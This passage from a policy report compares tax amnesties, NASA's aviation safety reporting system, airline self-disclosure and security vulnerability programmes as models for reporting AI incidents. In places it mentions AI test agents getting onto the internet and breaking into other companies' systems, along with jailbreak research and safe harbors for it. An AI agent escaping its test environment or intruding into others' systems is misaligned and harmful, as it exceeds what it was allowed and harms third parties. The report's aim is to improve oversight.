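Most amnesties do much worse than Argentina's. *Tax Amnesties* (Le Borgne and Baer, 2008), a review for the International Monetary Fund, concludes that the costs often exceed the benefits and that successful amnesties are the exception. Headline receipts tend to overstate what an amnesty gains, because some of the money would have come in anyway and some honest taxpayers may become less willing to pay. *Analysis of Tax Settlement Programs as Amnesties*, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, adds that even broad amnesties mostly attract people with small debts and honest mistakes. Argentina's was an exception, since the richest 0.1% accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rise in declared assets.

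Repeated amnesties make the problem worse. Italy has held many, and 9colonne's *Amnesty brought Italy around 150 billion euros over the last 50 years* puts their total receipts at €148.1 billion in 2022 money. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, once complained that a new disclosure programme was arriving less than two years after the last. An Italian evader could reasonably expect another chance. However, receipts did not simply decline. The 1991 amnesty raised €10.4 billion, the 1995 one €8.4 billion, and the 2003 one €28 billion. The 2003 terms may have been broader, or there may have been more evasion to forgive by then, as critics of repeated amnesties would expect.

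The evidence from US states is somewhat more direct. *Economic and political determinants of tax amnesties in the U.S. states* (Le Borgne, 2006) found that states are more likely to declare an amnesty when short of money, and that politics affects the timing. A taxpayer who follows the state budget can therefore make a decent guess about when the next amnesty will come. Erdogdu (2022) cites a finding by Luitel and Sobel that each repeated amnesty brings in less short-term revenue than the one before.

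Whether waiting pays depends on the risk of detection between amnesties. Suppose an evader can settle today for $1 million, expects the same offer in three years, and would owe $10 million if the tax authority found the account first. With a 5% chance of detection over those three years, waiting costs $1.45 million on average (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1), or $450,000 more than settling now. Anyone who can save more than that by hiding the money for another three years will wait. If the chance of detection is 20%, waiting costs an extra $1.8 million, and far fewer people will do it.

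A rising penalty also discourages waiting. Over three rounds of the US offshore programme, the standard penalty rose from 20% to 25% to 27.5%, so an evader who held out for a better offer would have faced a worse one. In 2011 the head of the IRS presented the second round as a way to settle "once and for all". In *IRS Tax Amnesty Once More With Feeling* (2011), the tax blogger Taxgirl took this to mean that there would be no more chances. A third round opened four months after the second closed. It had no deadline, and Taxgirl complained that the IRS reserved the right to change the terms at any time. Yet the second round had drawn more people than the first. When the IRS softened its terms for small accounts and unintentional errors, it applied the changes to earlier participants too, so they lost nothing by coming forward early.

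### More evasion, and possibly more revenue

In Andreoni's model, a permanent amnesty encourages cheating because it insures cheats against bad luck. In Langenmayr's model, the uncertainty is about detection, because people decide whether to evade before they know how likely they are to be caught. Suppose the tax on a hidden account is $100 and an evader who gets caught pays $250. The chance of being caught is 70% if someone leaks the bank's records and 10% if no one does, and the two cases are equally likely. Evasion then costs $100 on average, the same as paying the tax.

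Now suppose evaders can disclose for $110 after learning whether there has been a leak. If there has not, they stay silent and expect to pay $25. If there has, they disclose and pay $110 instead of an expected $175. The average cost of evasion falls to $67.50, so some people who would have paid the tax now hide the money.

Langenmayr tested whether the 2009 US programme increased evasion, using deposits that Americans held in a group of offshore centres. Langenmayr compared these with the deposits of a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries (about three-quarters Canada) whose deposits had followed a similar path before 2009. After the programme began, American deposits fell by less than the synthetic country's, which Langenmayr takes as evidence that evasion increased.

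That inference looks shaky, and the theoretical argument seems stronger than the test. A declared account is still an offshore deposit, so the data cannot distinguish people who had started evading from people who had stopped. The group of offshore centres also leaves out Switzerland, where the IRS was concentrating its efforts. An evader who moved money from Zurich to Singapore would have raised the group's total without any new evasion.

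Even in the model, a government can gain on balance because an evader can assemble the records more cheaply than an inspector can. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and estimated that a case cost them about €2,600 on average after a voluntary disclosure and €22,400 without one. A typical disclosure brought in between €38,000 and €51,000. The estimate is based on only 18 replies, and about a sixth of the respondents said that disclosures increased their work.

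Leonard and Zeckhauser's point about pairing an amnesty with tougher enforcement is the more important reply to the critics. Le Borgne and Baer, though sceptical of amnesties, also say that the most successful ones rely on better enforcement. Argentina had two failed amnesties and then, within a few years, a record success as data exchange became a real prospect, so a history of amnesties need not ruin the next one. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo cite research showing that participation in Switzerland's amnesty rose significantly after the country joined the exchange system. They also cite an estimate that the system closed about 70% of Denmark's gap in taxes on offshore wealth.

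Fairness is another reason to pair an amnesty with tougher enforcement. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that when an authority has long ignored a rule, suddenly imposing heavy penalties on the few people it has the resources to audit can damage trust, and that a limited amnesty beforehand gives everyone notice. It cites an Australian case in which the tax office stayed silent while professionals told clients that a mass-marketed scheme was legal, then treated the investors as cheats. The office later waived interest and penalties, but years afterwards most of those who had settled still thought the deal was unfair.

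### From bank accounts to AI models

A government planning a declaration window for AI models could make detection more likely before the window opens, as happened in the US and Argentina. It might first obtain customer records from data-centre operators, or protect and reward insiders who report hidden models, as Birkenfeld reported UBS. The new powers would not have to be working by then, since Argentines responded to data exchange two years before it began. But AI companies are probably harder to bluff than households, because they have a better idea of what a regulator can see.

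Companies would be tempted to make quiet disclosures here too. A company could list a model in its next regular filing without mentioning that it had already run the model undeclared for a year. That may be good enough if the government mainly wants to know what is running now. If it wants to learn about past accidents, it needs companies to use the formal route, and the penalty for doing so should not be so heavy that they prefer quiet disclosure. Langenmayr's point about administrative costs applies fairly strongly, since a company can search its own logs far more cheaply than an outside investigator can reconstruct what an AI agent did.

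The biggest difference is that a bank account exists only because a bank keeps a record of it. Once UBS handed over its list, the IRS knew who owned an account and could ask how much was in it. A company that runs its own model on its own chips has no counterpart to the bank. Chip sellers and cloud providers may know roughly how much computing power it has, but not what its models can do, what staff use them for or what has gone wrong. The foreign property that Argentines declared is a small reason for optimism, because no data exchange covered it. But many of its owners may also have been declaring bank accounts and decided to declare everything at once.

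Declared wealth is also hard to hide again, because the authority can compare each year's return with the last. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo give this as one reason the Argentine gains persisted. An AI company may replace its main internal model within months, so whatever it declared during the window would soon be out of date. To learn about the next model, the government would need a continuing duty to report.

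## Aviation safety reporting and its limited immunity

People in aviation have been reporting their own mistakes for fifty years. In the US, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send these reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences, does not normally learn who wrote each report. Airlines disclose their own violations directly to the FAA under a separate programme, which failed badly at Southwest Airlines in 2007. An AI company is in some ways more like Southwest than like an individual pilot, though people who propose reporting schemes for AI often have ASRS in mind.

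### How the system began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots had told their company's new internal reporting programme, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). United had warned its own pilots, and the FAA knew too, but nobody had an established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

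In spring 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. It promised not to use a report against the person who sent it and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about sending such sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish anyone, to redesign the programme and receive the reports.

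NASA's version opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, 108 of which drew a response from the FAA or others (*NASA aviation safety reporting system*). The FAA's 1975 offer had already included a waiver and a use restriction, so people mainly distrusted the FAA as the recipient of the reports.

### What happens to a report

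Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies through an assigned altitude. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report counts towards a waiver only if the pilot sends it to NASA within ten days. NASA date-stamps the identification strip at the top of the form, which has the pilot's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

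If something is unclear, an analyst telephones the pilot. The call has to come early because NASA then cuts off the identification strip, returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies and the aircraft's number. They combine reports of the same event, classify the causes, and add the more informative reports to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals. NASA said in 1996 that it had handled more than 338,000 reports without exposing a reporter, and the FAA's 2021 rules still record no breach.

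When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA cannot order a correction, but it sends a de-identified alert to whoever can make one. In 2023, for example, it sent the FAA an alert about two official charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA arranged to correct the charts.

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and it now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical stages of a flight. Reynard thinks it reasonable to say that the system has saved lives,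 but admits that no one can document the accidents it has prevented.

### The FAA waives the punishment, not the violation

The FAA makes two separate promises. The first is a use restriction. The FAA will not ask NASA for reports, and since 1979 a federal regulation has barred it from using them, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. The second promise matters when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, perhaps from a controller who watched it happen. It can still investigate and make a formal finding of violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

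- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing. Lawyers who advise members of AOPA, a pilots' association, recommend filing for this reason, though in AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* they identify the "inadvertent" condition as a possible obstacle. A pilot can file any number of reports, but because the finding of violation stands, a pilot who has used the waiver must normally wait five years before using it again.

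Reports of accidents and crimes lose both protections. NASA forwards them, with the reporter's name, to the authorities that investigate such things.

In the first section's example, with F = 10, L = 5 and p = 0.2, even a full waiver could not persuade a firm to come forward. A report to NASA, by contrast, leaves p unchanged, because the FAA cannot see the report and the public cannot tell who wrote it. If the FAA finds the violation anyway, the reporter produces the strip and avoids F. The expected loss is therefore pL = 1 with a report and p(F + L) = 3 without one. Filing is worthwhile whenever there is a penalty to avoid and any chance of discovery.

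The FAA's waiver somewhat weakens deterrence by lowering the expected penalty for a violation from 3 to 1, but nobody can plan an inadvertent violation. The waiver may still make some people a little more careless, which is presumably one reason for the five-year condition.

The FAA narrowed its original waiver of punishment in 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard thinks that without this change, the system would have lost the waiver and then closed. Reynard also thinks a successful reporting system could start without any waiver, but not without a restriction on how reports are used.

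### Counting reports does not measure risk

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. Nobody knows that share, so the number of reports cannot show how often something goes wrong. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because there was much less flying during the pandemic. Monthly reports more than tripled between March 1996, when NASA received 2,568, and February 2026, but flying did not become more than three times as dangerous.

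Even people close to the data can struggle to interpret a change in the number of reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from employees of charter operators, and its monthly count fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the fall could reflect seasonal effects or better safety, but also that fewer people may have been taking part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation calls the year's decline encouraging but plans to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

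The waiver probably also skews the sample. A pilot has the most to gain from filing when somebody else saw the mistake, so the database may overrepresent errors that controllers notice relative to those that only the crew knew about. NASA's analysts do not check whether reports are true, and the system's rules forbid them from contacting other people to do so.

The reports show what kinds of failure occur, and often why. By Reynard's count, reporters admit to human error in more than 70% of them. One clear account of a misleading chart is enough reason to check the chart. A government with a similar system for AI could learn that agents under test sometimes find a way onto the internet, and how they do it. The reports would not show whether one company's agents do so more often than another's, because a company with more reports might just be better at noticing these incidents.

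### Two programmes without an independent recipient

Alongside ASRS, the FAA has two programmes in which reports go to organisations with a stake in the matter.

| | ASRS | Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation | Employees of a participating airline | The airline |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The airline and the FAA | The FAA |
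| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation | Protection from FAA enforcement and company discipline based on the report | A letter of correction or similar instead of a fine |

The Aviation Safety Action Program lets an airline learn about problems in its own operations and fix them directly. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, points out that employees may withhold information if their employer will read their reports, and that a company may suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. Other airlines also learn nothing unless the airline passes its reports on, which was the problem with United's programme in 1974. However, most airlines with such programmes support sharing their reports with NASA.

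These programmes also depend on an agreement among the airline, its union and the FAA, so they can end for reasons unrelated to safety. In the late 2000s, pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta and Comair lapsed amid disputes between the companies and their pilots' unions. ASRS does not depend on such an agreement, and pilots at those airlines could still report to NASA.

The programme's limits can also be too loose to exclude reports that don't merit protection. In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, Scovel (2008), then the Transportation Department's inspector general, told Congress about a fatal accident in which an aircraft engine sucked in a mechanic during maintenance. The pilots reported it through an employee programme, which accepted the report. An FAA inspector objected to the acceptance and Scovel agreed, but he found that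 the FAA's guidance did not exclude fatal accidents. Accident investigators were going to examine the death anyway, so the authorities had little to gain by offering protection in exchange for an account of it.

Airlines themselves can report their own violations through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. To qualify, an airline must stop the violation immediately and tell the FAA before the FAA finds out some other way. The violation must not look intentional or suggest that the airline is unfit to operate. The airline must also propose a fix for the underlying cause, with a schedule and a follow-up audit. In 2007, a single FAA inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without asking a manager.

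### Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. Southwest had no adequate system for tracking these checks and missed them on 46 aircraft, which flew for up to nine months in violation of the order. Scovel counted 61,224 such flights and estimated that they carried 6 million passengers.

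Southwest discovered the problem on 14 March 2007 and the next day told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who supervised the inspectors responsible for the airline's maintenance. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the supervisor to make sure that it did. The supervisor instead encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme. Southwest's disclosure, filed on 19 March, stated that the violation had stopped, but the aircraft kept flying until 23 March with the supervisor's verbal permission. They made 1,451 flights after Southwest first told the FAA about the problem. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

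The supervisor later admitted knowing that the statement was false and explained that "grounding the SWA aircraft would have negative consequences for the FAA". The proposed fix was to counsel staff on reviewing the orders properly and to add one employee. The supervisor accepted the fix with no record of a review and closed the case a few weeks later. The FAA did not obtain a list of the affected aircraft until November, so for eight months it could not check whether Southwest had disclosed them all.

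Two FAA inspectors exposed what had happened. On 22 March, one of them saw a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack in an aircraft that the inspector believed was on the list. After he raised his concerns, someone made an anonymous complaint against him, which the supervisor indicated came from a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint, but the FAA took the inspector off oversight duties for five months. By April, an internal review had concluded that the supervisor condoned the flights, but the FAA merely moved the supervisor to another office. It didn't begin enforcement against Southwest until November, and the case became widely known in 2008, when Congress took up the inspectors' complaints.

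In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million. It settled for $7.5 million, which would double if the airline failed to make specified improvements, according to AviationPros. FlightGlobal reported that the settlement added 13 safety requirements. The FAA counted 59,791 flights, so the settlement came to about $125 a flight.

Scovel (2008), in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines*, blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the local FAA office. An inspector who had worked under a supervisor in that office joined Southwest only two weeks after leaving the FAA, and managed both the airline's compliance with safety orders and its disclosures to the FAA. Internal complaints about the supervisor dated back to 2005, when the office's manager objected that Southwest had been able to "disclose" a violation that an FAA inspector had already found.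 The FAA learned nothing from that disclosure, but Southwest still received the lighter treatment given for self-disclosure.

Weak detection made the problem worse. When Southwest came forward, the FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, and 21 important inspections were overdue. Southwest could disclose the same sort of violation repeatedly with little consequence. Between December 2006 and March 2008 it disclosed eight violations of four orders, and the FAA accepted five of the eight into the programme. An airline that expects forgiveness each time has less reason to pay for a proper tracking system.

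Scovel still supported disclosure programmes and did not want the FAA to return to relying mainly on fines. The main recommendations were that a second official review each disclosure, that inspectors verify the fix, and that former inspectors wait, perhaps two years, before dealing with the FAA on behalf of an airline they used to inspect. Scovel also wanted the FAA to rotate supervisors and create an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. The FAA rejected rotation and only partly accepted the independent office. In 2020 the DOT Office of Inspector General again criticised oversight of Southwest, because FAA inspectors were not evaluating the airline's risk assessments or safety culture.

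### Would it work for AI?

The events of 2026 are a good argument for a system like ASRS. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report in late May, when its staff saw test agents on the internet, an independent body could have told every developer to check for the same problem, without naming the source. Anthropic might then have found its own break-ins almost two months earlier. Something similar happened in aviation when United knew of a danger and TWA, the next airline to meet it, did not.

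But with so few frontier developers, de-identification would often fail. Let q be the chance that readers recognise the company from a de-identified report, and assume that recognition brings follow-on costs but no penalty. Reporting then costs

qL + (1 − q)pL

With the same numbers as before, reporting costs the company 1 + 4q and silence costs it 3, so it reports only if q, the chance of recognition, is at most one half. If the company broke no rule, F is zero and silence costs only 1, so reporting never leaves it better off, however well the recipient hides the company's name.

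The recipient could keep q low by publishing only the part that others can use. An alert such as "Check whether your evaluation partner left an internet connection open" reveals much less than an account of the attack. This approach works better for near misses and faulty test environments than for spectacular incidents, which may be recognisable in any form. However, vague alerts are harder to act on, and the public would learn less.

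Pilots also have a more direct interest in safety than AI companies do, because they are on the aircraft. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems, most of the immediate harm falls outside the company. AI companies do want to avoid disasters, but they compete fiercely, and a rival may learn something about a new model from a report, so they are unlikely to trust a recipient that their competitors control. TinyFish (2026), an AI company, criticises SAFE, a proposed industry exchange for AI incidents, because reports would go to the alliance behind it and companies that disclose would have no safe harbor.

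An engineer who misconfigures a test resembles a pilot more than the company does. The engineer has made a personal mistake, may fear discipline, and can probably explain how it happened. But colleagues would often recognise the engineer from the report, just as competitors would recognise the company.

Finding a counterpart to NASA would take some work, because the recipient would need people who can read an agent's logs and judge what went wrong, and many of those people work for the developers. NASA's ban on continuing jobs with airlines is easier to apply because aviation has plenty of retired pilots. Someone would also have to act on the alerts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could handle many of the reported problems, perhaps without new powers specific to AI.

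ASRS's exclusions would also matter, because its waiver covers only inadvertent violations that cause no accident. An AI scheme with the same limits could protect a developer whose test agent reached the internet by mistake and did no harm, but perhaps not one whose agent damaged another company's systems. It would not protect a company that knowingly ran an undeclared model. The airlines' disclosure programme is a closer precedent for undeclared deployments, but it carries the risks that Southwest exposed.

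Those risks may be greater in AI. With so few frontier developers, the same officials would deal with the same companies for years, and those companies would be the officials' obvious future employers. An AI regulator could adopt Scovel's second review and waiting period from the start. Before granting any leniency, it could also require a company to list every model version and test run affected, the equivalent of an airline's list of aircraft.

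Someone outside the company should then check that list. In March 2008, a year after its disclosure, Southwest rechecked its figures at the request of Scovel's office and found one more aircraft that had missed the same fuselage inspections.

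## Vulnerability disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers

In computer security, the person reporting a flaw is usually an outsider who found it in someone else's system and may have broken the law while looking for it, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is usually admitting their own mistake. Many companies and government agencies now promise not to pursue legal action against these outsiders if they follow published rules. AI researchers have been asking for a similar promise since at least 2024.

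### How a disclosure programme works

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's records. An organisation with a vulnerability disclosure programme handles it roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The organisation publishes a list of the systems outsiders may test and the methods they may use.
2. **Authorisation.** It declares that it regards testing within those rules as authorised and will not take legal action over it.
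3. **Report.** A researcher who finds a flaw describes it through a designated form or address, having done no more than necessary to prove that it exists.
4. **Repair.** The organisation checks the report and fixes the flaw.
5. **Coordinated publication.** The researcher keeps the details private until users are safe, and then may publish them.

Anthropic's policy is typical. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the policy limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw and forbids them to copy or delete data. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

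A bug bounty pays researchers for useful reports. An organisation can run a disclosure programme without one, and researchers don't need to receive a bounty to be protected.

The safe harbor protects the researcher who reports a flaw, but not the organisation whose system was at fault. If the flaw has exposed customers' data, the company still has to notify them wherever the law requires it, and regulators can still penalise the company. Companies run these programmes because they would rather hear about a flaw from a researcher than from an attacker. In the earlier model, a disclosure programme mainly raises the detection probability p, since more people look for problems and fewer are afraid to report them.

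### Why authorisation matters in US law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. Even a well-meaning researcher who probes a bank's website may be doing so without authorisation, which is why the second step above is so important.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the policy's definition of good-faith research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

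The policy limits federal prosecutions but doesn't stop companies from suing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, warn that researchers may still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks, is a further risk. The organisation's own authorisation removes much of the risk of a lawsuit, since a company that has invited people to test its website would have little basis for suing them for doing so.

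Congress has never required companies in general to issue such invitations, but the government has required its own agencies to do so. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies within 180 days and to bring all their internet-facing systems into scope within two years. CISA's template for these policies recommends a safe harbor, according to *Safe Harbor*, a guide from HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations. By the end of 2022, agencies had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities reported through a platform that CISA provides. Agencies might have found some of these themselves, but the number suggests that outsiders will report many flaws once they have permission and somewhere to send them.

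### How Uber used its bug bounty to hide a breach

In 2014 a hack of Uber exposed the names and driver's licence numbers of 50,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Uber's data security. It also required the company to report any further breaches, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

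In 2016, while an earlier breach at Uber was still under investigation, two hackers took data on millions of its users. Uber had disclosed the earlier breach, but this time its chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, told his team to keep the matter "tightly controlled" and negotiated with the hackers for weeks, according to the law firm Sidley's *White Collar* (2022). Uber paid them $100,000. In return, they signed a nondisclosure agreement, promised to destroy the data, and falsely stated that they had never taken or stored any.

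Uber made the payment as a bug bounty. The appeals court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes an effort to recast the hack as "research" into "vulnerabilities". Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed it, but he did not tell Uber's general counsel. The public learned of the breach in November 2017, after Uber had changed chief executives.

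This looked like an ordinary bounty because an outsider had found a weakness and the company had paid for the information, but it differed in the order of events and in what the money bought.

| | Ordinary programme | Uber in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Before the testing | After the hackers had taken the data |
| What the finder does | Proves the flaw and stops | Downloaded data on millions of people |
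| What the company pays for | A useful report, if it pays at all | Silence and a promise to delete the data |
| Publication | Once the flaw is fixed | A nondisclosure agreement prevented it |

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime that someone else committed). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Prosecutors had wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge refused because the case was the first of its kind, according to Anderson (2024) in the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief*. The next person convicted of a similar offense may therefore be treated less gently.

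On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so he had no felony to conceal. One lawyer said that Uber's security team had understood a payment to work this way, and that nobody had ever been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement. Judge McKeown answered that the hackers had not really qualified for the programme before they got in, and was troubled by the "retroactive pasting over", the Daily Journal reported.

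The court upheld both convictions in March 2025. That November, it refused a rehearing and issued an amended opinion by McKeown (*USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). The appeal ended when the Supreme Court declined to take the case (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

The case shows that a bounty can lower the detection probability as well as raise it. In the first section's example, where F is $10 million, L is $5 million and p is 0.2, silence costs a company $3 million on average. If the company cuts p to 0.05 by paying the only outsiders who know, that average falls to $750,000, so any payment below $2.25 million leaves it better off. A bounty raises p only if the finder is eventually free to speak.

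Legitimate programmes share some features with the Uber case. HackerOne tells organisations that a clear statement of authorisation may help them distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach they must report under some privacy laws. That is reasonable if the organisation gave authorisation beforehand and the researcher kept to the rules, but Uber tried to get the same benefit by backdating its permission. Anthropic's terms also restrict telling third parties about a flaw without notice. Read literally, this could include regulators, although Anthropic presents the rule as a matter of timing.

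A few rules would have made Uber's scheme harder to carry out. A company could let whoever finds a flaw publish it after a fixed period, whether or not it has been repaired, and exempt reports to the authorities from any nondisclosure agreement. It could also require a lawyer outside the security team to approve large payments. An AI developer whose agent broke into another firm's system would be similarly tempted to call the break-in "research" and pay for the victim's silence, though Sullivan's conviction would make it risky for the developer's security chief to sign such an agreement.

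### The case for a safe harbor in AI research

A researcher can show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions or leaks private information just by typing prompts, without breaking into any computer. But commercial models require an account, and in early 2024 a company could close the account over testing that its terms of service forbade. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

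They therefore proposed a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbor, in which it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts. The second has no close equivalent in ordinary software security, where researchers can often test a copy of a program on their own computers.

Protecting researchers is difficult because someone studying a model's misuse may type exactly the same words as someone trying to misuse it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts deserve protection, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI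 helped researchers get in.

They also describe researchers choosing less controversial topics to avoid trouble, or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with each other and with colleagues. It shows that experienced researchers were worried, but not how many flaws went unreported as a result.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting legal protection for outside researchers. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Klyman and colleagues wrote nearly a year later that few had done so. Several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered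 comprehensive protection.

### What companies have adopted

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and tests for unintended outputs, which may fall outside the Justice Department's definition of security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that HackerOne had pressed it for further guidance.

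Under HackerOne's guide, a company should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. Both rules would reassure a nervous researcher. The standard provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose, but less of the technical one, because a limited exemption from the terms of service is not quite a promise to keep an account open.

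HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the standard. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that tells us little, because HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default and leaves customers to choose the AI version. The large developers do have reporting channels of their own:

| Company | What it offers outsiders | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A disclosure programme on HackerOne that accepts anonymous reports | Its definition of good faith covers testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability |
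| OpenAI | A vulnerability programme on Bugcrowd, a form for harmful content, and a network of outside testers | OpenAI selects the testers and commissions their work |
| Google | A vulnerability programme for its AI products | Excludes one of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and sends content violations elsewhere |
| IBM | A written safe harbor | Covers research into security flaws |

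The definition in IBM's policy (IBM, 2025) closely follows the Justice Department's. A policy like that probably covers someone who finds that a model steals passwords on request. A researcher who finds that it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves is in a much weaker position, although that finding may matter just as much.

A company's promise also cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. For example, possessing sexual images of children is a crime even for a researcher documenting a model that produces them. *FLARE-AI* found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

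### FLARE-AI and the problem of where to send a report

*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

The larger problem is sharing reports between companies. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to each other. Anyone who found such a trick had to contact each company separately and fill in a different form each time. Airlines had a similar problem before NASA's reporting system opened.

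The reporting system that *FLARE-AI* introduces tries to fix this with one form. It works as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question leads to guidance on the proper authorities and stops the normal submission.
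2. The form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory.
3. The software produces a report that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests who should get it.
4. The researcher downloads the report, sends it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, or does both.

The form's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to it. But a commitment to receive reports does not give researchers a safe harbor, so a researcher who uses the form still depends on the legal terms of each company that receives the report.

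FLARE-AI also differs from NASA's system in having no intermediary who reads the reports. It does not store them centrally, which protects researchers and avoids creating a single collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. But if five people report the same problem to five companies, no analyst can notice the pattern unless all five chose to send copies to the same database. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports about flaws they had already found. These trials helped to remove confusing questions but could not show whether the system leads people to report more flaws, which the designers leave for future research.

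### The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act

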